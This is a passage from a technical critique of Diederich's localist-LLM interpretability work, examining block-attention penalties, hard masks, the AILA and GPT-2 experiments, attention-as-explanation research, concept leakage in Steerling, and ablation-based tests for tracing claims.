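The problem is worse for whole models. Diederich takes the starting cost to be the router's uncertainty about which domain an input belongs to, and sets the localist threshold for recruiting a model at 50. Even with 1,000 equally likely domains, the uncertainty is only 6.9 nats. Dividing by 50 and rounding up, as the formula requires, gives a limit of one specialist model, but he recruits two in his healthcare example. The limit also leaves out the cost that a specialist can save by handling its own inputs better.

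According to a further result, adding a specialist preserves the guarantees of the existing models, provided the router sends each input to only one model. This is correct if the models share no weights and the older ones aren't trained further. If the older models continue training, the router now sends some of their inputs to the new specialist, which changes the loss they minimize. In either case, the older models have guarantees to preserve only if the localization theorem holds for them.

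Diederich makes an even stronger claim about rules, that the probability of compliance approaches certainty as the system strengthens margins in response to violations. But the bounds concern attention weights, so at most they could show that the model attends to the rule about chest pain. They don't show that attending to the rule leads the model to advise emergency care.

### Penalizing attention directly

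The later design for GPT-2 penalizes cross-block attention directly, which avoids most of these difficulties and needs no margin. Diederich gives no theorem for this version, but he writes that the constraints "mathematically ensure" block structure in the layers that matter most, and that analysts could prove that certain flows of information are impossible.

A finite penalty can't guarantee strict block-local attention, because attention outside the blocks can still lower the total loss if it improves predictions enough. Diederich says that strict block-local attention corresponds to λ going to infinity, and he describes the blocks in his best model as guidance rather than rigid constraints.

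One can prove something weaker. Suppose that a model with almost no cross-block attention can reach a prediction loss of 2.5, and that no model can do better than 2.0. Any model that training prefers to the block-local one must have a lower total loss, so its penalty term can't exceed the difference of 0.5. With the same λ in every layer,

cross-block attention ≤ 0.5 / λ

which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.05 for λ = 10. This shows that the dial works in the intended direction. But it limits an average over the training text, which the designer could simply measure, and it allows a single conversation to have far more attention across its boundaries.

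### A hard mask

A designer who needs a guarantee can impose one with a mask. Before the softmax, the program replaces the score of every position outside the block with minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get exactly zero attention, regardless of what the user types or what the model has learned. Ordinary language models already use this kind of mask to stop each position from attending to later ones.

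In the earlier example, "Chest pain began after heavy lifting", the word "lifting" put 0.3 of its attention on "heavy", 0.1 on itself and the rest on other blocks. With a mask and the same scores, the first two weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the other four words get nothing. All the attention is then inside the block, and its entropy can't exceed log₂ of the block's size, which is 2.3 bits for a block of five. The mask provides the same kinds of guarantee as Diederich's two bounds, without assumptions about margins, temperature or penalties. An auditor could verify it by inspecting the masking code and the list of block boundaries.

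A mask can't make an exception for something important outside the block, which is the drawback Diederich sees in sparse attention. But the mask could follow the same semantic blocks as the penalty rather than a fixed window of nearby words, and a designer could apply it in only some heads. The model should train with the mask in place, because a model that has learned to rely on distant words would probably predict badly if a mask added later cut them off.

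A mask doesn't determine which word within the block a head attends to, or ensure that the block boundaries make sense. If only the late layers are masked, earlier layers can also carry information across the boundaries. But the mask's guarantee about attention weights holds, and the proof takes one line of algebra.

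## What the experiments with localist LLMs show

The theorem assumes the concentrated attention it was supposed to derive, so the case for localist LLMs rests on measurements of trained models. Diederich published two sets of experiments in November 2025. He trained a small transformer from scratch for the first, AILA, and adapted GPT-2 Small for the second.

### Five settings of the dial

The AILA model has two layers, three attention heads per layer and about 23 million parameters. Diederich trained it on about 2.1 million tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of 43,411 tokens. Each block was a fixed stretch of five tokens. He trained three models at each of five settings of the locality dial, using different random seeds, and tested how well they predicted the next word. He measured their attention on samples of 200 tokens.

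| λ | Perplexity | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) | Equally weighted positions | Weighted fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.51 ± 0.24 | 79.4% | 5.36 | 41 | 5.40 |
| 0.8 | 9.81 ± 0.39 | 76.6% | 7.01 | 129 | 2.23 |
| 0.6 | 4.65 ± 0.09 | 84.7% | 7.14 | 141 | 1.61 |
| 0.4 | 4.67 ± 0.11 | 84.9% | 7.17 | 144 | 1.33 |
| 0.0 | 4.66 ± 0.12 | 84.1% | 7.18 | 145 | 1.07 |

The fifth column restates the entropy as the number of positions that would give the same figure if they shared the attention equally.

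The table gives little support to Diederich's main conclusion that a moderate setting, λ = 0.6, predicts better than the distributed baseline and is easier to interpret. The two perplexities differ by 0.01, far less than the variation between runs with different seeds. The moderate model spreads its attention as widely as if it were divided equally among 141 positions, compared with 145 for the baseline, so an auditor who can't interpret the baseline's attention is unlikely to be able to interpret the moderate model's.

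Attention changes substantially only near λ = 1.0, where perplexity is 83% higher than the baseline's. The setting of 0.8 is the worst of the five. It more than doubles perplexity and lowers entropy by only 0.17 bits. (Diederich's text describes this result as falling between the extremes, but his own table contradicts that.)

Diederich also measured attention at six further settings. Of the total fall in entropy, 78% happens between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1.0, but perplexity jumps earlier, between 0.6 and 0.8. A designer who raised λ gradually would therefore see perplexity get worse well before gaining much localism. Diederich takes the sharp change in attention as confirming the threshold λ* in his theorem. But he reports no measured margins for these models, so nobody can calculate where the threshold should have been.

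Some of the apparent drop in performance may come from the rule for stopping training. One passage gives a limit of 10 epochs, or passes through the training text. The note to the results table mentions up to 60 epochs for the baseline, and early stopping once perplexity on the validation text fell below 10. If training ended soon after a model reached that threshold, the perplexity of 9.81 at λ = 0.8 may partly reflect the threshold itself. That model trained for only four epochs, while the others had five or six. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models at λ = 1.0 and λ = 0.4 both had five epochs and ended at 8.51 and 4.67. Training every model for the same number of epochs, well past the point where each stops improving, would give a fairer estimate of the drop in performance.

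The idea that some locality could help prediction is reasonable. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, start from the finding that restricting attention to a window of recent tokens, usually done to save computation, can also improve a model. They prove that, at fixed numerical precision, global and local attention can each recognize patterns that the other can't, and that combining them can recognize more than either alone. Diederich instead suggests that moderate penalties stop the model from learning accidental patterns in the training text. His results don't test either explanation, because attention at λ = 0.6 was hardly more local than at λ = 0.

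### A share greater than 1

Diederich reports a pointer fidelity of 5.40 at λ = 1.0, although a share of attention can't exceed 1. He attributes this to the anchors' importance weights, which add up to 1 within a block but to more than 1 across several blocks.

That explanation is incomplete. No single weight exceeds 1, so multiplying by the weights can only lower the figure for any one token. The total can exceed 1 only if it also adds up the figures for many tokens, as his formula in fact does:

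weighted fidelity = Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ aₜⱼ

Here aₜⱼ is the attention that token t gives to anchor j, and wⱼ is the anchor's weight. If a token gives 0.5 of its attention to an anchor with a weight of 0.6 and 0.3 to an anchor with a weight of 0.4, it contributes 0.42. Thirteen such tokens add up to 5.46.

The figures are easier to interpret if the sum covers one sample of 200 tokens and the correct anchors for each token are those of its own block. A token that spread its attention evenly over all 200 positions would then contribute 1/200, because the weights in its block add up to 1, and all 200 tokens together would score 1. The distributed model's 1.07 is close to that, and Diederich describes it as approaching the uniform baseline.

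On this reading, the localist model gave about five times as much weighted attention to its own anchors as a model whose attention did not depend on the blocks. The effect is real, but the baseline was very low. With five equally weighted anchors per block, a total of 5.40 means that the average token gave 13.5% of its attention to its own block. With fewer anchors or less even weights, the share would be lower.

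The entropy supports a similar conclusion, however Diederich calculated fidelity. His blocks had three to five anchors, so attention spread evenly over one block's anchors would have an entropy of 1.6 to 2.3 bits. The localist model's entropy was 5.36 bits, which is equivalent to attention spread evenly over 41 positions, or more than eight blocks. If each token could attend to at most 200 positions, an average entropy of 5.36 bits means that at least 39% of the attention fell outside the token's own block. Even the most localist model was therefore far from the theoretical bounds, although Diederich writes that his measurements follow them closely.

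### Whether the model could see the next word

The distributed models have the opposite problem, which is that their entropy seems too high. A model that predicts text from left to right must use causal attention, meaning that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The first token of a sample can attend only to itself, so its entropy is 0. The second has at most 1 bit, and the 200th has at most log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits. The highest possible average over a sample of 200 tokens is

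(log₂ 1 + log₂ 2 + … + log₂ 200) / 200 ≈ 6.23 bits

Ten of Diederich's eleven settings exceed this, ranging from 6.78 bits at λ = 0.9 to 7.18 bits at λ = 0. He also says the sequences in his experiments are 64 positions long, and attention over 64 positions can have at most 6 bits of entropy. A value of 7.18 bits would be possible if every token could attend to all 200 positions, including those after it.

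The fidelity figures support the same conclusion, if the reading above is correct. Under causal attention, early tokens can attend to only a few positions, so some of their attention must fall on their own blocks. With equally weighted anchors, uniform attention would then give a total of about 3.1, not 1.

This matters because, during training, the model receives a whole passage and predicts the next word at every position at once. In "Chest pain began after heavy lifting", it has to predict "pain" at the position of "Chest". If that position can attend to the next one, the model can copy the answer. In actual use, there are no later words to copy, so the model would perform far worse than it did in testing.

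Copying could also explain why such a small model picked the right next word 84% of the time. Its perplexity of 4.66 on encyclopedia articles also looks far too good for a two-layer model trained on 2.1 million tokens. GPT-2 Small has more than five times as many parameters and had already learned from a large amount of web text, yet after Diederich tuned it on his own book, its perplexity on that book was 7.57. The comparison is rough because the texts and vocabularies differ. Diederich considers the small model's performance weak, and writes that the best language models have "near-zero perplexity", although perplexity can't be lower than 1.

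The evidence that the model could see ahead is not conclusive. The inference from entropy assumes that Diederich averaged over all positions in texts of about 200 tokens. It would fail if the texts were longer, although causal attention could average 7.18 bits only in texts of about 390 tokens or more, and only if it were almost perfectly even. It would also fail if he measured only the later positions or added the entropies of the two layers. His description of anchors mentions the attention they receive from "subsequent positions", which suggests a causal model, but his formula for attention sums over every position in the text and includes no mask. The high accuracy could also have other causes, such as counting the filler tokens that programs add to make passages equally long.

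Anyone with the trained model could quickly check whether it is causal by changing the last word of a passage and running the model again. In a causal model, every prediction made before that word stays the same. If the earlier predictions change, the perplexities in the table mostly measure how easily each setting lets the model copy the words it is supposed to predict, and the comparison between localist and distributed models has to be redone.

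### GPT-2 and a single book

The GPT-2 experiments should not have this problem, because GPT-2 comes with a causal mask. Diederich tuned GPT-2 Small on *The Psychology of Artificial Superintelligence*, a book he published in 2021. He compared an ordinary baseline, a full penalty in every layer, and three schedules in which the penalty rises with depth, the steepest being the quintic schedule (exponent β = 5). He ran each configuration with five random seeds.

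| Configuration | Perplexity | Increase over baseline | Fidelity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed baseline | 7.57 | | 0.119 | 2.42 |
| Quintic schedule | 7.87 | 4% | 0.194 | 2.43 |
| Full penalty in every layer | 9.27 | 22% | 0.509 | 2.31 |

Diederich concludes that the quintic schedule is the best design because it makes attention interpretable with almost no loss of performance. The loss is indeed small, but entropy rose slightly, so attention became no more concentrated. Fidelity, which in these experiments measures how well attention stays inside its block, rose from 0.119 to 0.194. If it is read as a share of attention, about four-fifths still crossed a boundary, and about half did even under the full penalty.

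The quintic schedule also raised perplexity almost as much as the full penalty did for the same gain in locality. It added 0.40 to perplexity for each 0.1 of extra fidelity, while the full penalty added 0.44. Most of the schedule's advantage in perplexity therefore comes from changing attention less.

An average across layers could hide the schedule's effect, because the schedule is meant to make the last layers local and leave the early ones alone. If the fidelity figures average all 12 layers equally, and the whole improvement took place in the last three, each of those would have gained about 0.30, which would be a useful change in the layers closest to the output. To show this, Diederich would need to report fidelity for each layer, averaged over many texts, for both the baseline and the quintic model.

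His theoretical argument for steep schedules is weaker than he suggests. He estimates that a layer with a dial setting of λ keeps about (1 − λ)² of its access to the wider context, and says that with β of at least 4, about 90% of layers keep more than 95%. But with β = 5, his formula gives 96% for layer 5, 91% for layer 6 and 40% for layer 9, so only six of the 12 layers stay above 95%.

The two studies together also show that entropy alone establishes little, because a model can have concentrated attention without any localist training. The ordinary GPT-2 baseline has an entropy of 2.42, much lower than the 5.36 of AILA's most localist model, although the models and texts are different. Attention sinks may account for much of the concentration in GPT-2.

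The differences in perplexity are unlikely to be accidents of a particular training run, because the models were trained with five different seeds. But all the text comes from one book, by one author on one subject, and other text, such as a hospital's messages or a bank's contracts, might divide into blocks quite differently.

### How an 89% cost became 4%

Diederich has posted three versions of the GPT-2 paper, and its main result changed greatly between them.

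| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Fixed, five tokens each | Found by similarity, 2 to 10 tokens each |
| Training runs per setting | One | Five |
| Perplexity with the quintic schedule | 14.64 | 7.87 |
| Perplexity compared with the baseline | 1.89 times | 1.04 times |

The baselines were nearly the same (14.64 divided by 1.89 is about 7.7), so almost all of the change is in the localist models. The first version argued that an 89% increase was modest and that safety-critical users could accept it, but the later results make that argument unnecessary.

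Diederich credits the new blocks for the better predictions. This is plausible, because a fixed boundary can separate "suspicious" from "activity", and a model that has to treat them as unrelated will predict worse. But he also presents the revised design's low fidelity as an advantage, saying it leaves the model flexible. The new models may predict better because the blocks fit the text, or because the penalty now has less effect on attention. Comparing fixed and similarity-based blocks at the same fidelity would separate these explanations. If the similarity-based model still had much lower perplexity, the blocks would explain the improvement.

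The revision also changes what a reader can conclude about the shape of the schedule. In the first version, the model predicted better as the schedule got steeper, and Diederich concluded that localizing the last layers is critical for AI safety. But a steeper schedule also applies a smaller total penalty, which would be expected to improve prediction even if the position of the penalty made no difference. Neither study includes a fair test, which would hold the total penalty constant and move it between early and late layers.

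### The safety-alert sentence

Diederich's example sentence about a safety alert describes a neural network that finds something suspicious in a patient's brain scan. One of the revised versions includes an appendix about this sentence, generated by Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. In the last layer, 91% of the attention from the word "alert" goes to other words in its own block, such as "triggering", "automated" and "safety", 7% goes to "brain scan", and 2% goes to the rest. According to the appendix, an auditor could see at once what drove the prediction, and the architecture guarantees this transparency. The weights illustrate what the design is meant to do and were not measured.

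Diederich's measurements for the sentence look very different. Fidelity falls with depth, from 0.62 to 0.31, even though the penalty increases with depth and should raise fidelity. In the last layer, where the penalty is strongest, at least 63.5% of the final full stop's attention crosses a block boundary, including 58.4% that goes to "The neural network".

The penalties may have had an effect despite the fall in fidelity, because the baseline's fidelity might fall more steeply. A comparison with the baseline on the same sentence would show whether it does. But the only detailed example conflicts with the claim that the last layers are the most local.

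An attention sink could explain the 58.4% at least as well as Diederich's reading that the subject of the sentence drove a safety decision. Sinks can occur in small models too. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) examined a two-layer transformer that processed short formulas such as "id + id * id". Almost all of the attention went to a few positions, typically among the first, rather than staying near each token as expected.

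A simpler problem is that the model made no safety decision, because Diederich supplied the whole sentence, including the words "safety alert". GPT-2 uses the final full stop to predict what comes next, so attention from the full stop can't explain why "alert" appeared. Even if the model had written the sentence, it would have predicted "alert" at the position of the previous word, "safety". An auditor who wanted to know why the healthcare chatbot wrote "ambulance" would likewise have to look at the attention from the word just before it.

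### What readable attention has to cost

Diederich reports effects of localism on perplexity that range from no increase at AILA's moderate settings to a doubling. The settings that didn't raise perplexity hardly changed attention, and the largest increases come from experiments with fixed blocks. The most informative figure is probably the 22% increase for GPT-2 with a full penalty in every layer, because that model clearly did change, with fidelity more than four times the baseline's. However, that figure comes from only one small model and one book.

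A different design suggests that attention can become easier to read without such a drawback. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) trained models with 125 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Small. He didn't change how a head chooses positions, only what it carries from them. Each number in a head's value list passes through a sigmoid function, which limits it to between 0 and 1, so it can be read as the degree to which a feature is present at that token. Extra training pressures push these numbers to be near 0 most of the time and near 1 when the feature appears.

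Across five variants, Oskin found that 44–62% of the numbers became clear, selective detectors. Their share was highest in the deepest layers, where he describes detectors for abstract concepts and for people or plurals. The models did about as well as an ordinary baseline on three standard tests, although one variant had higher perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word. He ran each model with only one seed, so small differences mean little.

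If the chatbot attends to "chest pain", block penalties can help to show where the information came from. A readable value, as in Oskin's models, could show what the head took from it, which the penalties leave out. Oskin's models aren't a replication of Diederich's, however, and they don't show that attention stayed in a particular block.

Localist training also takes more computation. For a hypothetical model with a billion parameters and 50 blocks, Diederich estimates that calculating the penalties would add about 5% to the computation and increase memory use by 10–15%, and he says training might also need more steps. He hasn't trained a model of that size, and his estimates are for the original penalty on weights, not the later penalty on attention.

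### The dial after training

The perplexity results can't show whether users could turn the dial on a finished model, because each setting had its own model.

AILA's attention measurements are less clear on this point. They cover eleven settings, but Diederich reports trained models for only five and doesn't explain how he obtained the measurements for the other six. If he trained six more models, he left out their perplexities. If he adjusted a single trained model, the measurements would be the only evidence that the dial works after training, but the entropy and perplexity figures would describe different models, so readers couldn't combine them to judge the trade-off.

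A direct test would need only one trained model. Researchers could lower its temperature in steps and measure perplexity and fidelity on the same text at each step. They should also record how often the model's chosen word changes, because if the chatbot wrote "ambulance" in distributed mode and "pharmacy" in localist mode, inspecting the localist run would not explain the distributed answer.

### Limits that Diederich accepts, and replication

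Diederich calls AILA's fixed blocks a significant weakness and accepts that its results might not hold in larger models. He also warns that AILA's localist models may have trained quickly because they settled too early on a poor solution. He recommends testing models with 100–300 million parameters and 6 to 12 layers, which the GPT-2 study partly does, and then models with a billion parameters or more. Both studies measure only next-word prediction, so they don't show how localism affects answering questions or holding a conversation.

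He also acknowledges that neither entropy nor fidelity shows whether a person learns anything from the attention patterns. For GPT-2, he proposes asking AI safety experts whether the highlighted words are relevant, whether they leave out anything important, and whether they agree with the experts' own reasoning. For AILA, he suggests showing specialists the same predictions at different dial settings and measuring how well the specialists understand them. He reports no results from either study.

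No independent group appears to have published a replication of either set of experiments. AILA's small model and public dataset, WikiText, would make it easy to repeat, but the description omits details that affect the results, including the mask, the stopping rule and the source of the six extra settings. The GPT-2 study would be easier to check on a different book, with an untuned copy of GPT-2 as a further comparison and separate figures for each layer.

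## Whether the output really depends on the named components

An auditor who reads a localist LLM's attention or a Steerling concept score will usually assume that the answer depended on it. Diederich says this assumption is safe for his models. He accepts that attention in ordinary models is often a misleading explanation of their outputs, but argues that his penalties shape the attention itself, so there is "no gap between explanation and mechanism".

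An output depends on a component only if changing the component would change the output. Attention weights take part in the computation of every transformer, but the output may not depend on them in this sense. Suppose "ambulance" leads "pharmacy" by 3 points, and the head that attends to "chest pain" supplied 0.1 of that lead. The chatbot would have written "ambulance" without that head's contribution. The penalties don't train for dependence, because they train the model to keep its attention inside its blocks whether or not the information it collects affects the answer.

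### The dispute over attention in 2019

Researchers had a similar argument about older models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a text in both directions and then combined the results with a single layer of attention. One network correctly classified a film review as negative, with much of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found a different set of attention weights that focused on "was" and gave the same prediction.

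They repeated this search on many texts, looking for weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. The difference they found was often close to the mathematical maximum. Shuffling the weights at random also changed many predictions very little. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words identify the patients who have it.

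Jain and Wallace also ranked the words of each text by attention and by two measures of importance: how sensitive the prediction was to small changes in a word (its gradient), and how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. For film reviews, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. They warned that neither measure is a definitive test of importance, although the two generally agreed more with each other than with attention.

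One proposed explanation for the weak correlation between attention weights and gradients is that each word's internal state already held information about the other words. If the states at "waste" and "was" both hold the whole review's score, say −4, any weighted average of them is also −4. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had constructed them separately for each text, after detaching the attention from the network that computes it. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced a network to attend equally to every word, its F1 score for sorting news stories fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

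They then trained complete models to keep the original predictions while attending elsewhere:

loss = change in predictions − λ × change in attention

As a further test, they gave each set of attention weights to a simple model that processes words one at a time. If the weights pick out the important words, they should improve this model's performance too. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Task | Ordinary model | Model trained to attend elsewhere | Simple model with ordinary weights | Simple model with altered weights |
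|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |

This table partly supports each paper. The ordinary weights evidently contain information about which words matter, and on three of the four tasks the altered weights contain much less. But on film reviews, a complete, trained model predicted just as well while attending to quite different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one, and they advised caution to anyone looking for a single true explanation.

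The altered models raise a particular problem for block penalties. Diederich's loss has the same form, with a prediction term and a term that influences where attention goes. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that adding such a term can change the visible attention while barely changing the predictions. A localist LLM's attention could likewise satisfy the penalty while the information that determines the answer reaches the output another way.

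### What researchers have found since

In another 2019 experiment, Serrano and Smith removed attention instead of rearranging it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that removing words with high attention often made little difference, while removing words with low attention was sometimes catastrophic. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, summarize the same work more mildly, saying that attention did help to predict the effects but gradients predicted them better. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the use of attention to find out which words mattered, since other methods exist for that purpose.

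*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proved mathematically that an attention head's result does not determine its attention weights when the text has more tokens than each of the head's value lists has entries. For example, if three positions have values of 1, 2 and 3, putting all the attention on the middle position gives 2, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. In GPT-2 Small each value list has 64 entries, so the proof applies to any text of more than 64 tokens. Short blocks would help. For a block of ten tokens, normally only one set of weights gives a particular result, provided that all the attention stays inside the block. In Diederich's preferred GPT-2 model, most of the attention went outside the block.

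Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a way to make attention more useful, which was to measure how far to trust each head. They removed random parts of the input from 2,000 examples, 32 times each, and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed. From these 64,000 runs they learned one coefficient for every head:

influence of a passage = Σ (head's coefficient × head's attention to the passage)

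Suppose head A gives 0.7 of its attention to "chest pain" and 0.1 to the user's greeting, while head B gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Their average attention is similar for the two passages, at 0.40 for "chest pain" and 0.35 for the greeting. If the heads are instead weighted by learned coefficients of 2 for A and 0.1 for B, the influences are 1.41 and 0.26.

This worked about as well as running dozens of removals for every new answer, and took less than half the time of a single run of the model. Plain averaging did much worse, especially on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example about the length of a football player's field goals, a head in layer 19 attended to the relevant numbers, while a head in layer 25 attended to apparently unrelated text. One example proves little, but this one doesn't support the idea that attention becomes more informative nearer the output. A localist LLM applies the same penalty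 to every head in a layer, so its auditor would still need to measure which heads matter.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, pushed attention towards chosen words, which is closer to what Diederich does. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the attention on them by 16–24%. GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model did not become better at using context, a larger LLaMA model may have become worse, and in OPT-1.3B gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Yet OPT was clearly using some of these words, since replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing as many content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Dangal and Shakya conclude that what the model computes at the positions of such words matters much more than how much attention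 they receive.

I would not rely heavily on this result. OPT's average attention on a chosen word rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, the LLaMA experiments used just two random seeds, and the increase was confirmed only for words five tokens away.

### How information gets around a block

Suppose a three-layer model reads "Chest pain began after heavy lifting", and a hard mask confines the last layer's attention to the blocks "Chest pain", "began after" and "heavy lifting". One number in the residual stream represents chest pain. It starts at 1 for the word "pain" and 0 for every other word, and one head in each layer copies it in proportion to the head's attention weights.

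| | pain | after | heavy | lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1: "after" gives 0.5 of its attention to "pain" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2: "heavy" gives 0.6 to "after" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Layer 3: "lifting" gives 0.8 to "heavy" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

The model predicts the next word at "lifting". If each unit of this number adds 10 points to the score for "ambulance", chest pain contributes 2.4 points. In the last layer, "lifting" attends only to "heavy lifting", so an auditor who looked only at that layer would conclude that the chatbot was responding to the exercise.

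The detour adds almost nothing to the training loss. With the quintic schedule, the dial in these three layers would be 0, 0.03 and 1. The step from "after" to "pain" adds nothing, the step from "heavy" to "after" adds about 0.02, and the last step stays within its block. The route is even shorter if "lifting" attends directly to "pain" in the first layer, because the residual stream then carries the number to the output without using the last layer's attention.

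Ordinary transformers do mix words in this way, but only to a limited extent. *On Identifiability in Transformers* found that each position gradually gathers context while usually remaining recognizable as the original word, and that distant words become relevant only in the last layers. If that holds for GPT-2, Diederich's penalties are steepest in the layers where the model would normally use distant words. Training would then favor using them in the early layers instead, where the penalty for crossing a boundary is small.

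Diederich hopes for proofs that certain flows of information are impossible. Those proofs would have to cover the early layers too, because even a hard mask on the last layer ensures only that nothing crosses a boundary during that layer. Masking every layer would stop information from crossing at all, but the chatbot could then never connect the chest pain with the lifting.

### Concept leakage

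Steerling's concept scores do affect the output, but their labels can be misleading because of concept leakage, an idea Guide Labs credits to a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues. Guide Labs gives the example of a score labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. That score's contribution would be calculated correctly, but its label would be incomplete.

Leakage could decide an answer. For example, suppose a chatbot scores messages separately for formal tone and polite wording, and formal messages are always polite. Each point of formal tone adds 20 to the score for the word "doctor", and each point of polite wording subtracts 20.

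| Message | Formal tone | Polite wording | Effect on "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, about medicine | 0.95 | 0.90 | 19 − 18 = +1 |
| Formal, about something else | 0.85 | 0.90 | 17 − 18 = −1 |
| Informal, about medicine | 0.15 | 0.10 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| Informal, about something else | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

Both scores identify their concepts perfectly, and every formal message scores far above every informal one. But the formal-tone score also varies slightly with the topic, and subtracting the politeness score leaves only those small differences. As a result, the word "doctor" gains a point when the topic is medicine and loses one when it isn't, whatever the tone. An auditor who looked up the formal message about medicine would see that formal tone made by far the largest contribution, +19, and wrongly conclude that the chatbot chose the word because of the tone.

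Training encourages this because it raises the concept loss much less than it lowers the prediction loss. Scoring formal messages at 0.95 and 0.85, instead of a steady 0.90, raises the average concept loss by only about 0.0015. If "doctor" was otherwise tied with one other word, the extra point raises its probability from 50% to 73% and lowers the prediction loss by 0.38.

The most direct remedy is to use the correct labels in the output calculation instead of the model's own scores. Formal tone and polite wording would then both be 1 for formal messages, their contributions would cancel, and no information about the topic would reach the output. According to Guide Labs, Koh and colleagues did this at every step of training for their original concept bottleneck models. Steerling starts training this way but relies increasingly on its own scores, which it must use once deployed because it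 then has no correct labels. With this shift, the prediction loss can reintroduce leakage.

Guide Labs' other safeguards don't address this example. The independence loss compares the known concepts with the discovered ones, so it can't detect two known concepts working together. It also adjusts only the discovered part. Removing some of the residual part during training doesn't affect the known scores either. In a further check, a language model rates whether the words a concept favours match its label. This might reveal that formal tone strongly favours "doctor", but it would probably miss the same leak if it were spread thinly over fifty concepts.

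None of the four interpretability metrics that Guide Labs reports measures leakage directly. One could test for it by taking messages that are all equally formal and training a small classifier to guess their topic from the formal-tone score, which in the example it would always do correctly. This would show that the score contains information about the topic, but not that the chatbot uses it. To test that, one could replace each score with its correct label and see how often the chatbot's word changes.

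### When a small remainder decides

Information can also bypass the concepts through the residual part. In the earlier comparison of "ambulance" with "pharmacy", that part made up only 19% of the winning score but accounted for the whole lead. An auditor should therefore calculate:

residual share of the lead = lead from the residual part / total lead

Averages can hide cases where this share is high, because most words in a reply are easy to predict. If the residual part decides one word in a hundred, removing it will barely change the average concept share or most benchmark scores, even if that word is "ambulance". The auditor should remove the residual part and count how often the chosen word changes, with a separate count for the words on which the advice depends.

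### Five tests for a tracing claim

Suppose someone claims that a particular component made the chatbot advise an ambulance, which it did with a probability of 0.60. The component could be a concept score, a group of neurons or a head's attention to one block. The claim should pass all of these tests:

1. Remove the component. Replace its value with its average over ordinary messages, run the model again, and calculate log p(answer) before removal minus log p(answer) after it. If the probability falls to 0.15, the effect is 1.39.
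2. Keep only the component. Take a neutral message for which "ambulance" has a probability of 0.05, and insert the component's value from the original message. If the probability rises to 0.50, the component has restored 0.45 of the 0.55 difference, or 82%.
3. Swap its value between two inputs. Run "Chest pain began after heavy lifting" and "Back pain began after heavy lifting", then exchange the component's values. The two answers should change places. Also exchange values between messages that have the same label but different topics, which should change nothing unless the score leaks.
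4. Compare it with random components of the same size. Repeat the tests on, say, 100 randomly chosen components with as many units and similar activations. The named component should have a clearly larger effect than nearly all of them.
5. Measure what remains unexplained. Use the explanation to predict the results of many new removals, compare the predictions with what happens, and report the errors along with the residual share of the lead.

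The result of a removal test can depend on what replaces the removed value. Guide Labs points out that if a model wasn't trained with blanks in place of words, its response to one may reflect the blank's unfamiliarity rather than the missing word's importance. Steerling was trained on masked words throughout, so a mask is a fair replacement in its case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead stopped every attention head from attending to the removed words. Swapping values between real messages largely avoids the problem, although a value from one message can still be unusual in combination with the rest of another.

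People are most likely to skip the random comparison, though its result can be the most damaging. Guide Labs cites 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random versions of sparse autoencoders matched fully trained ones on some standard tests, including one of editing the model's behaviour. If removing almost anything of that size makes the chatbot stop saying "ambulance", an effect of 1.39 is no evidence for the label "chest pain".

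For the last test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeatedly remove a random half of the input and, each time, add up the influence scores of what remains. They then check whether these totals rank the runs in the same order as the actual probabilities. Even if the order is perfect, the predicted sizes could be wrong, so an auditor should also set a limit on those errors.

Diederich has not reported any of these tests for a localist LLM. An easy first test would be to replace "The neural network", the block that got most of the attention in his sentence about the safety alert, with "The new software" and compare the predictions for the next word. If the predictions barely changed, his interpretation of the attention would be wrong.

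### Backup pathways

A component can fail the removal test even though the model normally relies on it. Suppose head A adds 3 points to "ambulance", and a later head B supplies whatever is missing:

B's contribution = 3 − A's contribution

In an ordinary run, A contributes 3 and B contributes 0. If the auditor removes A, B contributes 3 and the total stays the same, so A looks irrelevant. Removing B alone also changes nothing. Only removing both lowers the total to 0.

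The auditor can remove A while holding B at 0, its value in the original run. The total then falls to 0, showing A's contribution. This works if the auditor already suspects B. Otherwise the auditor has to search for it, and GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three.

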